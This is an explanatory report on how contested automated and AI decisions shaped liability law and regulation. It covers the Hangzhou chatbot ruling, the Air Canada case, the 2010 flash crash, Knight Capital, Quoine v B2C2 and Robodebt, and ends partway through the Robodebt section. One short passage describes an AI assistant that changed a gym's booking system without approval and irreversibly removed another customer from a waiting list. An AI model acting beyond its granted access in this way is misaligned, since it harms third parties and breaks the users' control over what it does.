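# How single contested decisions by automated systems and AI agents have changed liability law and regulation

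## What it means to answer for a machine's decision

In early 2025 a chatbot gave a Chinese user, Mr. Liang, wrong information about a university campus and then generated a statement that he would get 100,000 yuan if the information proved incorrect. He sued the company that ran the chatbot for 9,999 yuan, and in December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim.

Courts and governments have dealt with disputes over computers' decisions for as long as computers have traded shares, priced goods and sent out bills. An automated decision is an outcome affecting someone that a computer system produces without a person deciding that case, such as a refused loan or a debt notice. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code, to pursue a goal that someone else set. Liability, the legal duty to make good a harm, is hard to apply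 to both because lawmakers wrote most of the rules with human choices in mind, and no human chose these outcomes. Sometimes the law changes after someone contests one of them.

### Who may have to answer

A machine cannot answer for its own decision. Only a legal person, meaning a human being, a company or another body the law recognizes, can owe duties or pay damages, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains. The Hangzhou judges took the same view of Mr. Liang's chatbot. Anyone seeking compensation therefore has to trace the machine's act back to a person or a company, and there are usually four candidates.

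The developer is the company that builds the AI system or model. The deployer is the company or public body that uses the system in its own operations, and the user is the person who gives the system its task. One company can fill two of these roles, as Mr. Liang's opponent did by building the language model and running the chatbot. The employee nearest the machine, such as the safety driver in a test car or the trader at the desk, may also have to answer for its decision, and is often the only person there when something goes wrong.

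Employees are seldom liable alone, because vicarious liability makes an employer answer for wrongs its staff commit at work, even if the employer itself was not careless. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarizes how the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of English lawyers, applied that rule to AI in July 2026. Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, since it is not a legal person, but an employer can be liable for a worker who misuses one. The panel also thought that a careless user would probably be liable for foreseeable harm, as would the developer of a narrowly targeted application. It thought the developer of a general-purpose model would mostly be safe from claims over uses it could not have foreseen. However, the panel expects a developer's exposure to liability to grow with the amount a system can do without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI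 developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Both considerations apply to the cases now arriving, which involve AI agents built on general-purpose models, and they have opposite effects on the developer's exposure.

Several parties might have to answer for a single action by an AI assistant. In August 2026 Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), described an assistant that a user had asked to book a gym class. The assistant changed the booking system without approval, removed another customer from a waiting list, and could not undo the removal. The displaced customer might blame the user, the company that sold the assistant, or the gym whose software gave it access.

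Some defendants have proposed the machine as a fifth candidate, as Air Canada in effect did when its chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not settle which of several companies should pay. Srinivasan (2026) points out that one company's agent may hand work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third, in a combination that no human picked. Unless somebody logged each handoff, the injured person has almost no way of showing which agent caused the harm.

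### The legal routes

A claimant must identify a defendant and a legal rule that makes that defendant liable. Each rule requires proof of different things.

In a contract dispute, the central step is attribution, which means treating what a machine did as the act of a person or company. If a shop's software accepts an order for a hundred chairs overnight, the shop has sold a hundred chairs, although no employee saw the order. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a 2024 United Nations text that countries may copy into their own statutes, attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Under an optional article, however, the buyer cannot hold the shop to the sale if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew or should have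 known this. A sale at one cent per chair would be an obvious example.

American lawyers reach similar results through agency law, the rules on when one party's acts bind another. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, lists the main tests. A company can be bound if it gave the agent actual authority, by instructions or by habitually letting it act, or if it led outsiders to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. It can also be bound if it ratified the act by knowingly keeping the benefits. Mr. Liang's claim failed on the question of authority. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the judges found no sign that the company had set up the chatbot to promise compensation, and thought nobody could reasonably rely on such output as the company's word.

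Contracts also let companies divide the risk among themselves. A vendor may promise to cover its customer's losses, or refuse to. Those terms do not bind consumers or regulators.

Where there is no contract, claimants usually sue in negligence, which covers harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A hospital could be liable if it misses a patient's illness because it relied on a diagnostic tool it never tested. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused a loss. To test causation, courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for the breach, though English judges can sometimes accept that the defendant contributed materially to it. A claim over a careless statement, known as negligent misrepresentation, also requires the claimant to have reasonably relied on what the defendant told them. Extreme carelessness can also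 be prosecuted as a crime.

Negligence also requires the harm to be foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of this kind. An agent's autonomy makes that hard to establish. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an email. The user can foresee that it will open the app, write the text and press send, but perhaps not the hundreds of other choices an agent may make on a longer task. The paper adds that users will find it harder to claim they were surprised as the dangers of agents become common knowledge. A well-publicized accident can therefore expose the next defendant to liability even if no court has ruled on the first.

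How much care is reasonable depends largely on what judges expect of a company. In Mr. Liang's case, they asked whether the provider had warned users conspicuously that answers might be wrong and whether it had used the industry's ordinary technical safeguards. They found that it had done both, and they did not require its answers to be accurate. They would have demanded more of a service for health care or emotional companionship.

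Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness or intent. The classic example is a company that blasts rock with explosives and must pay for a neighbor's broken windows however careful it was. Courts reserve strict liability for a few activities. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), doubts that US courts will extend it to AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful.

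Product liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defective product, such as a robot mower whose faulty sensor lets it run over a foot. In many countries it is a form of strict liability, except that the claimant must prove a defect. US claimants argue defects of design, for example that an agent lacked a step for human approval, or a failure to warn. Whether the rule covers a chatbot depends on the country:

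- In China the Hangzhou court classed generative AI as a service, partly because its quality cannot be inspected against a stable standard, and so applied the fault rule.
- In England the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not reach pure software, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the point.
- In the European Union, a directive of 2024 treats software developers, including developers of AI systems, as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own law, and the deadline for this one is December 9, 2026.

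According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the European rule will make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

People can also challenge a government agency's decision because the law gave the agency no power to make it. In such a case, called judicial review, a court can declare that the decision has no legal effect. If an agency's computer bills a pensioner for a debt that no statute allows it to claim, she owes nothing, and she need not prove that anyone was careless. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts automatically, failed because it had no legal basis.

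Regulators can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Under the EU's AI Act, they can fine a company that fails to disclose certain AI interactions. A state can also sue in its own name, for example to stop a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or rights, such as a factory polluting a town's air.

### How one dispute can change the law

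A court ruling settles what the loser must do, and it may also govern how other judges decide later cases. A small-claims ruling binds the loser much as a supreme court ruling does, but it has far less effect on later cases.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided the Air Canada dispute, hears small claims of up to $5,000, as Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me* notes. A winner can file the tribunal's order with the Provincial Court, which gives it the same force as that court's own orders, so the loser has to pay. But the Air Canada ruling is not a binding precedent, which later courts must follow and only a higher court in the same legal system can set. A tribunal like this one can set at most a persuasive precedent, which later judges may find convincing but are free to reject. In an unrelated housing dispute, a tribunal member described its past decisions as "not binding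 but which I find persuasive".

Higher courts sometimes hear a trivial case to set a precedent. The law firm Pushor Mitchell describes an appeal about a fee for moving into an apartment building. British Columbia's Supreme Court would ordinarily have refused to hear it because the sum was so small, but agreed because it wanted to establish how it would review the tribunal's decisions. Despite its name, that court ranks below the province's Court of Appeal, and a ruling of the Supreme Court of Canada binds every court in the country. In countries whose legal systems are based on written codes, such as China, a single judgment generally has less formal force in later cases.

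A ruling with little legal authority can still have wide influence. Business Law Today, an American publication, conceded that the Air Canada ruling "is not a court decision" but still presented it to companies as a warning. Texts with no official force can be influential too. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI is not law, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

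Many disputes never reach a judgment. A settlement ends a lawsuit by agreement, usually for money and often without admission of fault. It creates no precedent, although other companies may notice the amount. A public inquiry is an investigation that a government sets up to find out what happened and why. It can usually summon witnesses and publish their testimony, but it cannot order compensation, and the government may ignore its recommendations.

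A regulator may also respond by writing a regulation, a detailed rule made under powers the legislature has already granted. Or the legislature may pass a statute, which can override what the courts have decided. Public alarm does not always lead to new law. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have renewed calls for an EU law on AI liability, after an earlier proposal was withdrawn.

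### One decision and the system behind it

Mr. Liang complained about a single conversation. Many of the famous cases also formally involve one person and one grievance, but they are really challenges to a system that has made thousands of similar decisions.

How widely a ruling on one decision applies depends on where the fault lay. If an agency's computer uses the same unlawful formula for everybody, the reasoning that cancels one debt applies to all of them, and the agency may have to refund everything it collected on them. But a chatbot built on a language model gives answers that vary between conversations, so another customer might have received the right one. A court can hold the company liable for a wrong answer without learning much about how often the chatbot gives it.

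A claimant usually sees only their own letter or screen, while the company holds the records of everything else. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts should not treat missing evidence as neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. Claimants can also challenge the system directly through a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Regulators can often demand records that an individual would never see.

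A company can change an automated system before any judge rules on it. In February 2023, a year before it lost its case, Air Canada told the customer who had complained that it had noted the chatbot's "misleading words" so that it could update the chatbot, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

### Five questions to ask of every case

Asking the same five questions about a stock-market crash, a welfare debt and a computer break-in makes it possible to compare them, though they seem to have little in common. Mr. Liang's case shows how the questions can be answered.

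1. What did the machine decide? It generated false information about a campus and a promise of compensation that no employee had approved.
2. Who had to answer? The company that built and ran the chatbot had to defend itself, but it paid nothing.
3. Under what rule? The court rejected attribution and strict product liability, then applied the ordinary fault rule of China's Civil Code.
4. What changed, and how fast? Within a year of the conversation China had its first judgment on a provider's liability for false AI output, with a list of the precautions that the court expected. No statute changed.
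5. Did the case cause the change? Here it plainly did, because the change was the judgment itself.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which sets new product liability rules, grew out of a 2022 proposal and is dated October 23, 2024. It therefore predates the several widely reported incidents with AI agents that occurred a few months before the rules take effect in December 2026, and was not a response to them.

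## Automated trading, 2010 to 2020: market halts, trading controls and a disputed contract

Stock exchanges were among the first places where a program could lose other people's money before anyone could step in. By 2010 computers sent most of the orders on American exchanges. Two federal agencies supervised the markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the trading of shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Neither agency then had a rule to stop trading in a stock on every exchange at once when its price collapsed.

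### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, with investors already nervous about European debt, the Dow Jones share index fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It recovered nearly all of that in the next fifteen minutes. No news explained the fall. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin recount in *The Flash Crash* (2016). Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

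Staff at the SEC and the CFTC reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report dated September 30, 2010. They found that at 2:32 p.m. one large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share portfolio against a falling market. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and its price tends to move before the companies' share prices do.

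The investor left the selling to a program whose only instruction was to target sales equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, the program would aim to sell 1,800 in the next, and if volume doubled, it would aim to sell 3,600. The rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant the market could absorb more sales, which is usually fair but was wrong that afternoon.

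The early buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any time. By 2:41 they held more contracts than they wanted and began to sell too. Few outside buyers were left, so these firms largely traded with each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. It sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year the same investor had needed more than five hours to sell as many, using a method that took account of price and time.

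At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers came back during the pause and the price started to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover, because many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had switched off their systems. Some incoming orders met only "stub quotes", placeholder offers that nobody expects to use, at prices such as a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m., but sales at half price stood.

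### The argument over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the emphasis on one seller. It calculated that the investor's orders made up 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes when the price fell fastest. The investor sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising again. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the order pushed the market down through its size alone. They are weaker evidence against the staff's account, in which the harm came from other firms rushing to resell contracts they had bought from the program. CME also had its own reputation to protect, since the order had passed through its systems.

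Slides also titled *The Flash Crash*, which analyze the exchange's record of every E-mini trade, conclude that high-frequency firms did not cause the crash. These firms traded on May 6 much as they had on the three days before. The slides also cite a June 2010 survey in which over 80% of American retail financial advisers blamed overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

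Reporters widely named the fund manager Waddell & Reed as the seller, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The firm said that perhaps 250 other investors had traded the same contract that day and that it had not meant to disrupt the market. Selling a large position badly was not an offense. No regulator charged the firm, and the staff report did not name it.

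In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, at the request of the US Department of Justice. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he had modified ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders at once, always a few price steps away from where they could be filled. The software moved the orders as the price moved and eventually cancelled nearly all of them. To other traders, the orders looked like a crowd of sellers. Traders call this practice spoofing. According to the complaint, the program ran for more than two hours before the crash and put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market.

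Aldrich and colleagues tested that claim against the full record of E-mini orders, timed to the millisecond. They found a heavy surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from the market. On the sample days they studied, a surplus that far from the market had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that the large sell program was more consistent with the data. They added that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

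Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their analysis. Nobody outside the trading firms knows which signals the firms' algorithms used, so some may have reacted to the distant orders. The public feed of trades in a large S&P 500 fund also fell increasingly behind as the crash began, and the researchers could not tell whether this delay was a symptom of the crash or a reason traders withdrew.

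There was no trial, because Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a proposed settlement of the civil case, announced by the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including May 6, 2010, and accepted a permanent trading ban and more than $38 million in sanctions. The spoofing findings cover only conduct from July 16, 2011, when an explicit federal ban took effect, more than a year after the crash. Sarao had faced up to 380 years in prison. In January 2020 a judge gave him a year of home detention, on top of four months he had already spent in a London jail, because he had helped the government catch other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

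Sarao therefore answered for his own deceptive orders. Nobody paid compensation for the crash itself.

### Halts, then price bands

On June 10, 2010, five weeks after the May 6 crash and almost four months before the staff report came out, the SEC (2010) approved circuit breakers for individual stocks. If an S&P 500 share moved 10% or more within five minutes, every American trading venue had to pause trading in it for five minutes. The SEC said the rule was a response to May 6, so the crash plainly caused this change, even though the cause of the crash was still unknown. In September the SEC (2010) extended the breakers to about 1,000 large companies and approved clearer rules on which mistaken trades an exchange may cancel. Two months later it approved a ban on stub quotes.

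The circuit breakers reacted to trades that had already taken place, so they could not prevent a mistaken sale at a price far from the market. One such sale could also halt a stock that was otherwise trading normally. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, known as "limit up, limit down", which blocks such trades in advance. The exchanges began to phase it in on April 8, 2013.

Under this system, a computer sets each stock's reference price at the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. It then sets a band around that price, and no trade may take place outside it. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* gives widths of 5%, 10% or 20%, with a separate formula for the lowest-priced shares. Large companies get the narrowest band.

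Take a large company whose shares have averaged $50 over the last five minutes.

- The band is 5% of $50, or $2.50, on each side. Trades can take place between $47.50 and $52.50.
- A panicked program offers shares at $44. Under the 2010 rule the sale could have gone through, and the 12% drop would then have halted the stock. Under the bands no sale can take place below $47.50.
- If the lowest offer reaches $47.50 and stays there, a 15-second clock starts. Should buyers absorb the offers in that time, trading carries on.
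- If they do not, all venues pause the stock for at least five minutes.
- If the price drifts down gradually, the band follows it. The computer resets the reference price once the average has moved by at least 1%. At an average of $49, the band becomes $46.55 to $51.45.

The last step lets a price change in response to real news. Under these rules, a stock can still lose a fifth of its value in a day, but not in a second. On May 6, a 5% band around Accenture's price of $39.98 would have blocked any trade below about $37.98.

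The same 2012 package revised the market-wide halts. Falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now each stop all trading for 15 minutes if they happen before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends the trading day.

### The bands under strain: August 24, 2015

The first severe test came on a Monday morning, after a weekend of worry about world markets. The E-mini had fallen by its overnight limit of 5% before the stock exchanges opened at 9:30. In the next 15 minutes, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below Friday's close, according to an SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

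The bands triggered 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, while about 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. Most such products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares or other assets and trade like a single share.

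Two SEC economists, Gerig and Murphy (2016), found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the funds with the biggest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. Funds that lost the most standing orders to buy and sell were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the fewest. The quarter of funds that tracked the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that tracked it least. Size and ordinary trading volume made no consistent difference. In the sample, 180 of the 231 paused funds first paused before 9:45, even though the rules doubled the width of the price bands until then.

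The way the exchanges opened caused part of the trouble. The New York Stock Exchange still opened some stocks by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. A firm that trades in a fund has to know what the shares held by the fund are worth, and many of those shares had no current price on their home exchange.

The late openings also kept the market-wide halt from triggering, because it required a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index. The index used the last price from each company's home exchange, so for stocks that had not yet opened it used Friday's. At its lowest that morning, the index was 5.2% below Friday's close, while a large fund that tracks the same 500 companies and was trading at live prices had fallen 7.8%.

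The exchanges later amended the system several times. One change corrected the reference price for stocks that opened without a trade, because errors in it had been causing pauses at the wrong price. Two more, in force from November 2017, addressed the problems of August 24. Trading in a paused stock can now resume only after its home exchange has held an auction to find a new price. If buyers and sellers do not agree on a price, the exchange extends the auction and gradually widens the range of prices it accepts. In April 2019 the SEC made the bands permanent, after six extensions of the trial. It also ended the double-width bands at the open.

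The Federal Register's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) reports that in more than 90% of cases where a price reached the edge of its band, it moved back within five seconds. It also cites SEC economists, who found less extreme short-lived volatility than under the 2010 breakers. One study instead found more pauses and cancelled trades for smaller companies, but it covered the period before the reference price was corrected. The exchanges' own data suggested that narrower bands at the open could quadruple the number of times a stock reached the edge of its band, but the exchanges expected traders to avoid this by adjusting their quotes. The SEC accepted that and asked for a later check. In 2024 it refused a further amendment (Federal Register, 2024). The exchanges' most recent review, the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, found no need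 to recalibrate the bands but noted work on new ones for overnight trading.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

The price bands limit how far any trader's machine can move a price, but a firm can still ruin itself by trading at prices inside the band. Preventing that requires controls at the firm.

Knight Capital was one of the largest brokers in American shares, with about 10% of all trading. Its router SMARS split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent these to different exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the router's failure to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When Power Peg was in use, a counter had stopped it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved that counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still stopped.

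In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the on-off setting that had activated it. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On the morning of August 1, orders carrying the reused setting reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly. On the eighth, the setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending out pieces of each order because it received no signal that the order was complete. A customer's order for 200 shares could lead to purchases of many thousands. Within 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another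 $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million getting out of those positions.

Knight had several chances to prevent this or limit it:

- Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders.
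- Senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.
- Technicians trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers then ran Power Peg too.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could fail in a similar way.

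Knight broke the SEC's market access rule, which predated the accident. The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to block mistaken orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that he did not notice.

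Knight settled in October 2013 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It paid $12 million and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement of the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had cost the firm. Knight had merged with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013.

The SEC held Knight, the deployer, to account without having to settle who inside the company was to blame. The violation was the missing controls, so the SEC did not need a victim who could prove a loss. Nor did it need to show that anyone at Knight intended the orders, because a "willful" breach of securities law requires only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. The SEC named no individual as a defendant, not even the technician who missed the server, and faulted Knight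 for having no written procedure for a second check. It also criticized Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it malfunctioned. Proposals to require shutdown controls for AI models are meant to close a similar gap.

Knight also could not shift its loss to the people who had traded with it. The New York Stock Exchange applied the cancellation rules it had clarified after the flash crash and cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. Knight had to honor its system's trades in all the others.

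### Rules for the exchanges, and for AI traders

Knight's failure still influenced the next rule, Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity). The SEC held a public meeting on trading technology two months after the accident, proposed the rule in March 2013 and adopted it in November 2014. The SEC had other reasons for the rule, including botched share launches at the exchanges BATS and Nasdaq in 2012.

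Regulation SCI covers exchanges, clearing houses, the largest alternative trading venues and the firms that publish consolidated prices. They must test their systems, keep backups that can restart trading by the next business day, and review everything once a year. When a system fails, they must begin to correct it and tell the SEC at once, and send a written notice within 24 hours. Most of this was voluntary before 2014. The regulation does not apply to ordinary brokers, so it would not have covered Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed to extend it to the largest brokers. It withdrew that proposal in June 2025, along with another that would have restricted how brokers use predictive software, including AI, to steer their customers.

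None of these rules distinguishes an AI agent from an older program. The market access rule applies to the broker whose connection carries the order, even when customers direct their own trading through it. So if a customer's AI agent sends orders to an American exchange through a broker, the broker needs controls on them, just as it would for orders typed by a person. Those controls should stop an agent that tries to buy $50 million of shares for a customer with $50,000, but they will probably miss one that misreads its instructions and puts the whole $50,000 into the wrong company, because that order is ordinary in size and price. Who bears the loss then depends on the contract between the customer and the agent's supplier. FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, warned in its December 2025 oversight report that agents may act beyond what their users intended,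 and advised firms to consider where a person should approve an agent's actions. This is advice under existing rules and creates no new limit.

### Quoine v B2C2: when the machine's price is absurd

A private dispute in Singapore raised the question of whether someone who profits from another party's malfunction may keep the money, a question Knight's counterparties never had to argue. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where the trading firm B2C2 used its own software to place buy and sell orders around the clock.

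On April 19, 2017, a Quoine program that normally copied prices from other exchanges and filled the market with offers was not working, because staff had not made the updates it needed after a password change. With few offers left, Quoine's platform wrongly calculated that some customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency Ether no longer had enough security for their loans. It automatically bought Ether on their behalf, at whatever price was available, to close out the loans.

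The only offers left were B2C2's. Its programmer had given the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per Ether for when it lacked enough market data. That was about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. In seven trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin, then roughly $3.7 million. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on Quoine's terms, which made completed orders irreversible.

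Quoine's main defense was mistake. In Singapore, as in England, a court can undo a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other side knew. A Singapore court had earlier applied that rule to a website that sold printers worth S$3,854 for S$66 to buyers who realized the price was wrong. But when two programs make a contract, no person is thinking about it at that moment.

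In February 2020 the Court of Appeal, Singapore's highest court, decided the contract claim for B2C2 by four to one. The majority considered the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trade. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he set out to profit from this. A programmer who set a price of 10 bitcoin as a trap for broken systems would fail that test, but the majority found that B2C2's programmer had not set one. They also thought that the customers' mistake was to assume that Quoine's platform would never close out their loans in such conditions, and that they had not been mistaken about the price.

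Jonathan Mance, a retired British judge who sat on the court, dissented. In his view, the court should have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Mance saw no reason why B2C2 should keep a windfall merely because it had left the trading to a computer that could not recognize the problem.

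The majority's rule lets traders rely on a completed trade and makes the firm that ran the faulty platform bear the loss from its own neglect. But under the rule, courts examine a programmer's state of mind at a time when there may have been no mistake to notice, so a programmer who never thought about unusual cases is better protected than one who did. How well the rule works also depends on the software. The judges stressed that both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so what the programmer intended was a fair guide to what the program would do. An agent built on a language model may reach a price that appears nowhere in its code, and asking what its developer had in mind about that price would often reveal little.

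The ruling binds lower courts in Singapore and has been persuasive elsewhere. The Law Commission for England and Wales discussed it at length in its 2021 advice on smart legal contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically, and concluded that existing law could accommodate them without a new statute. The UN model law on automated contracting has an optional article on unexpected outcomes that differs from the majority's approach. Its test is based on what the two parties could have expected or known, so it does not require identifying a programmer.

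Mance's reasoning is closer to this than the majority's, but the case was at most one of several influences on the model law, which followed years of negotiation between governments. The principle that nobody may take advantage of an obvious error is also much older than the case. The article would still leave room for argument on the facts of 2017. Quoine's customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. Whether B2C2 should have known that would depend on whether a court looked at the moment of the trade, when its staff were not watching, or at the following day, when anyone reading the records could see it.

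## How individual challenges ended Robodebt in Australia, 2015 to 2026

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits agency, used a computer program to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare, and then billed them. Australians call the scheme Robodebt. The program used simple arithmetic, not AI, and applied the same faulty assumption to everyone whose pay varied.

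Ministers expected Robodebt to save $4.7 billion (all sums are in Australian dollars until the Michigan case below), according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The scheme delivered $406 million in savings and cost $971 million.

### How averaging invents a debt

Australian benefit recipients report their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight, and it pays them less, or nothing, for fortnights in which they earned more. The tax office's records show only the total an employer paid someone over a year or part of one, not how much they earned each fortnight. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Lawyers call this income averaging.

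Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting that she earned nothing in them. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is $500 a fortnight, the first $100 of earnings does not affect it, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

1. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that year.
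2. The program divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight.
3. For each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, the program compares its $1,000 with the zero she reported and treats her figure as wrong.
4. A person who earns $1,000 is due only $50, which is $500 minus half of $900. She received $500, so the program counts $450 as overpaid.
5. Over 13 fortnights that comes to $5,850.

Averaging annual income across fortnights would have given the right answer for a man who earned a steady $1,000 every fortnight and hid it, so Robodebt did catch some real overpayments. But many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work, and for them the average doesn't match what they earned each fortnight. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy wrote that this should have been obvious to the responsible ministers and senior officials.

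### Who had to prove what

When the two figures did not match, Centrelink could have asked employers for payroll records to find out which was wrong. Instead, the program sent the recipient a letter telling her to confirm or correct her income by a set date. If she did not answer, or sent too little evidence, the program treated the averaged amount as her income in every fortnight and issued a debt.

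The burden of proof had moved to recipients, who had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes several years old, to show that they had not earned more than they had reported. Failing to reply had the same effect as admitting the debt, even for people who had moved house and never saw the letter. The Commonwealth government could then take the money from tax refunds, bank accounts or future benefits, or hand the debt to private collectors. In 2017, Centrelink took $11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She told AAP that the money equalled six months' wages, in an interview carried by Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

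Under the social security statute, a person owes a debt if she received a benefit she was not entitled to. Someone in the government has to be satisfied, on evidence, that she was overpaid, and by how much. An average is some evidence about a year's income, but on its own it is no evidence about income in a particular fortnight. The legal case against Robodebt rested on that lack of evidence, and it did not require anyone to examine the code or a programmer's intentions, as the judges in the Quoine case had to.

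### Twenty-nine wins that changed nothing

Anyone who received a debt could ask for a review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where they could have the decision reconsidered cheaply and without a lawyer. By May 30, 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaged tax data as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions.

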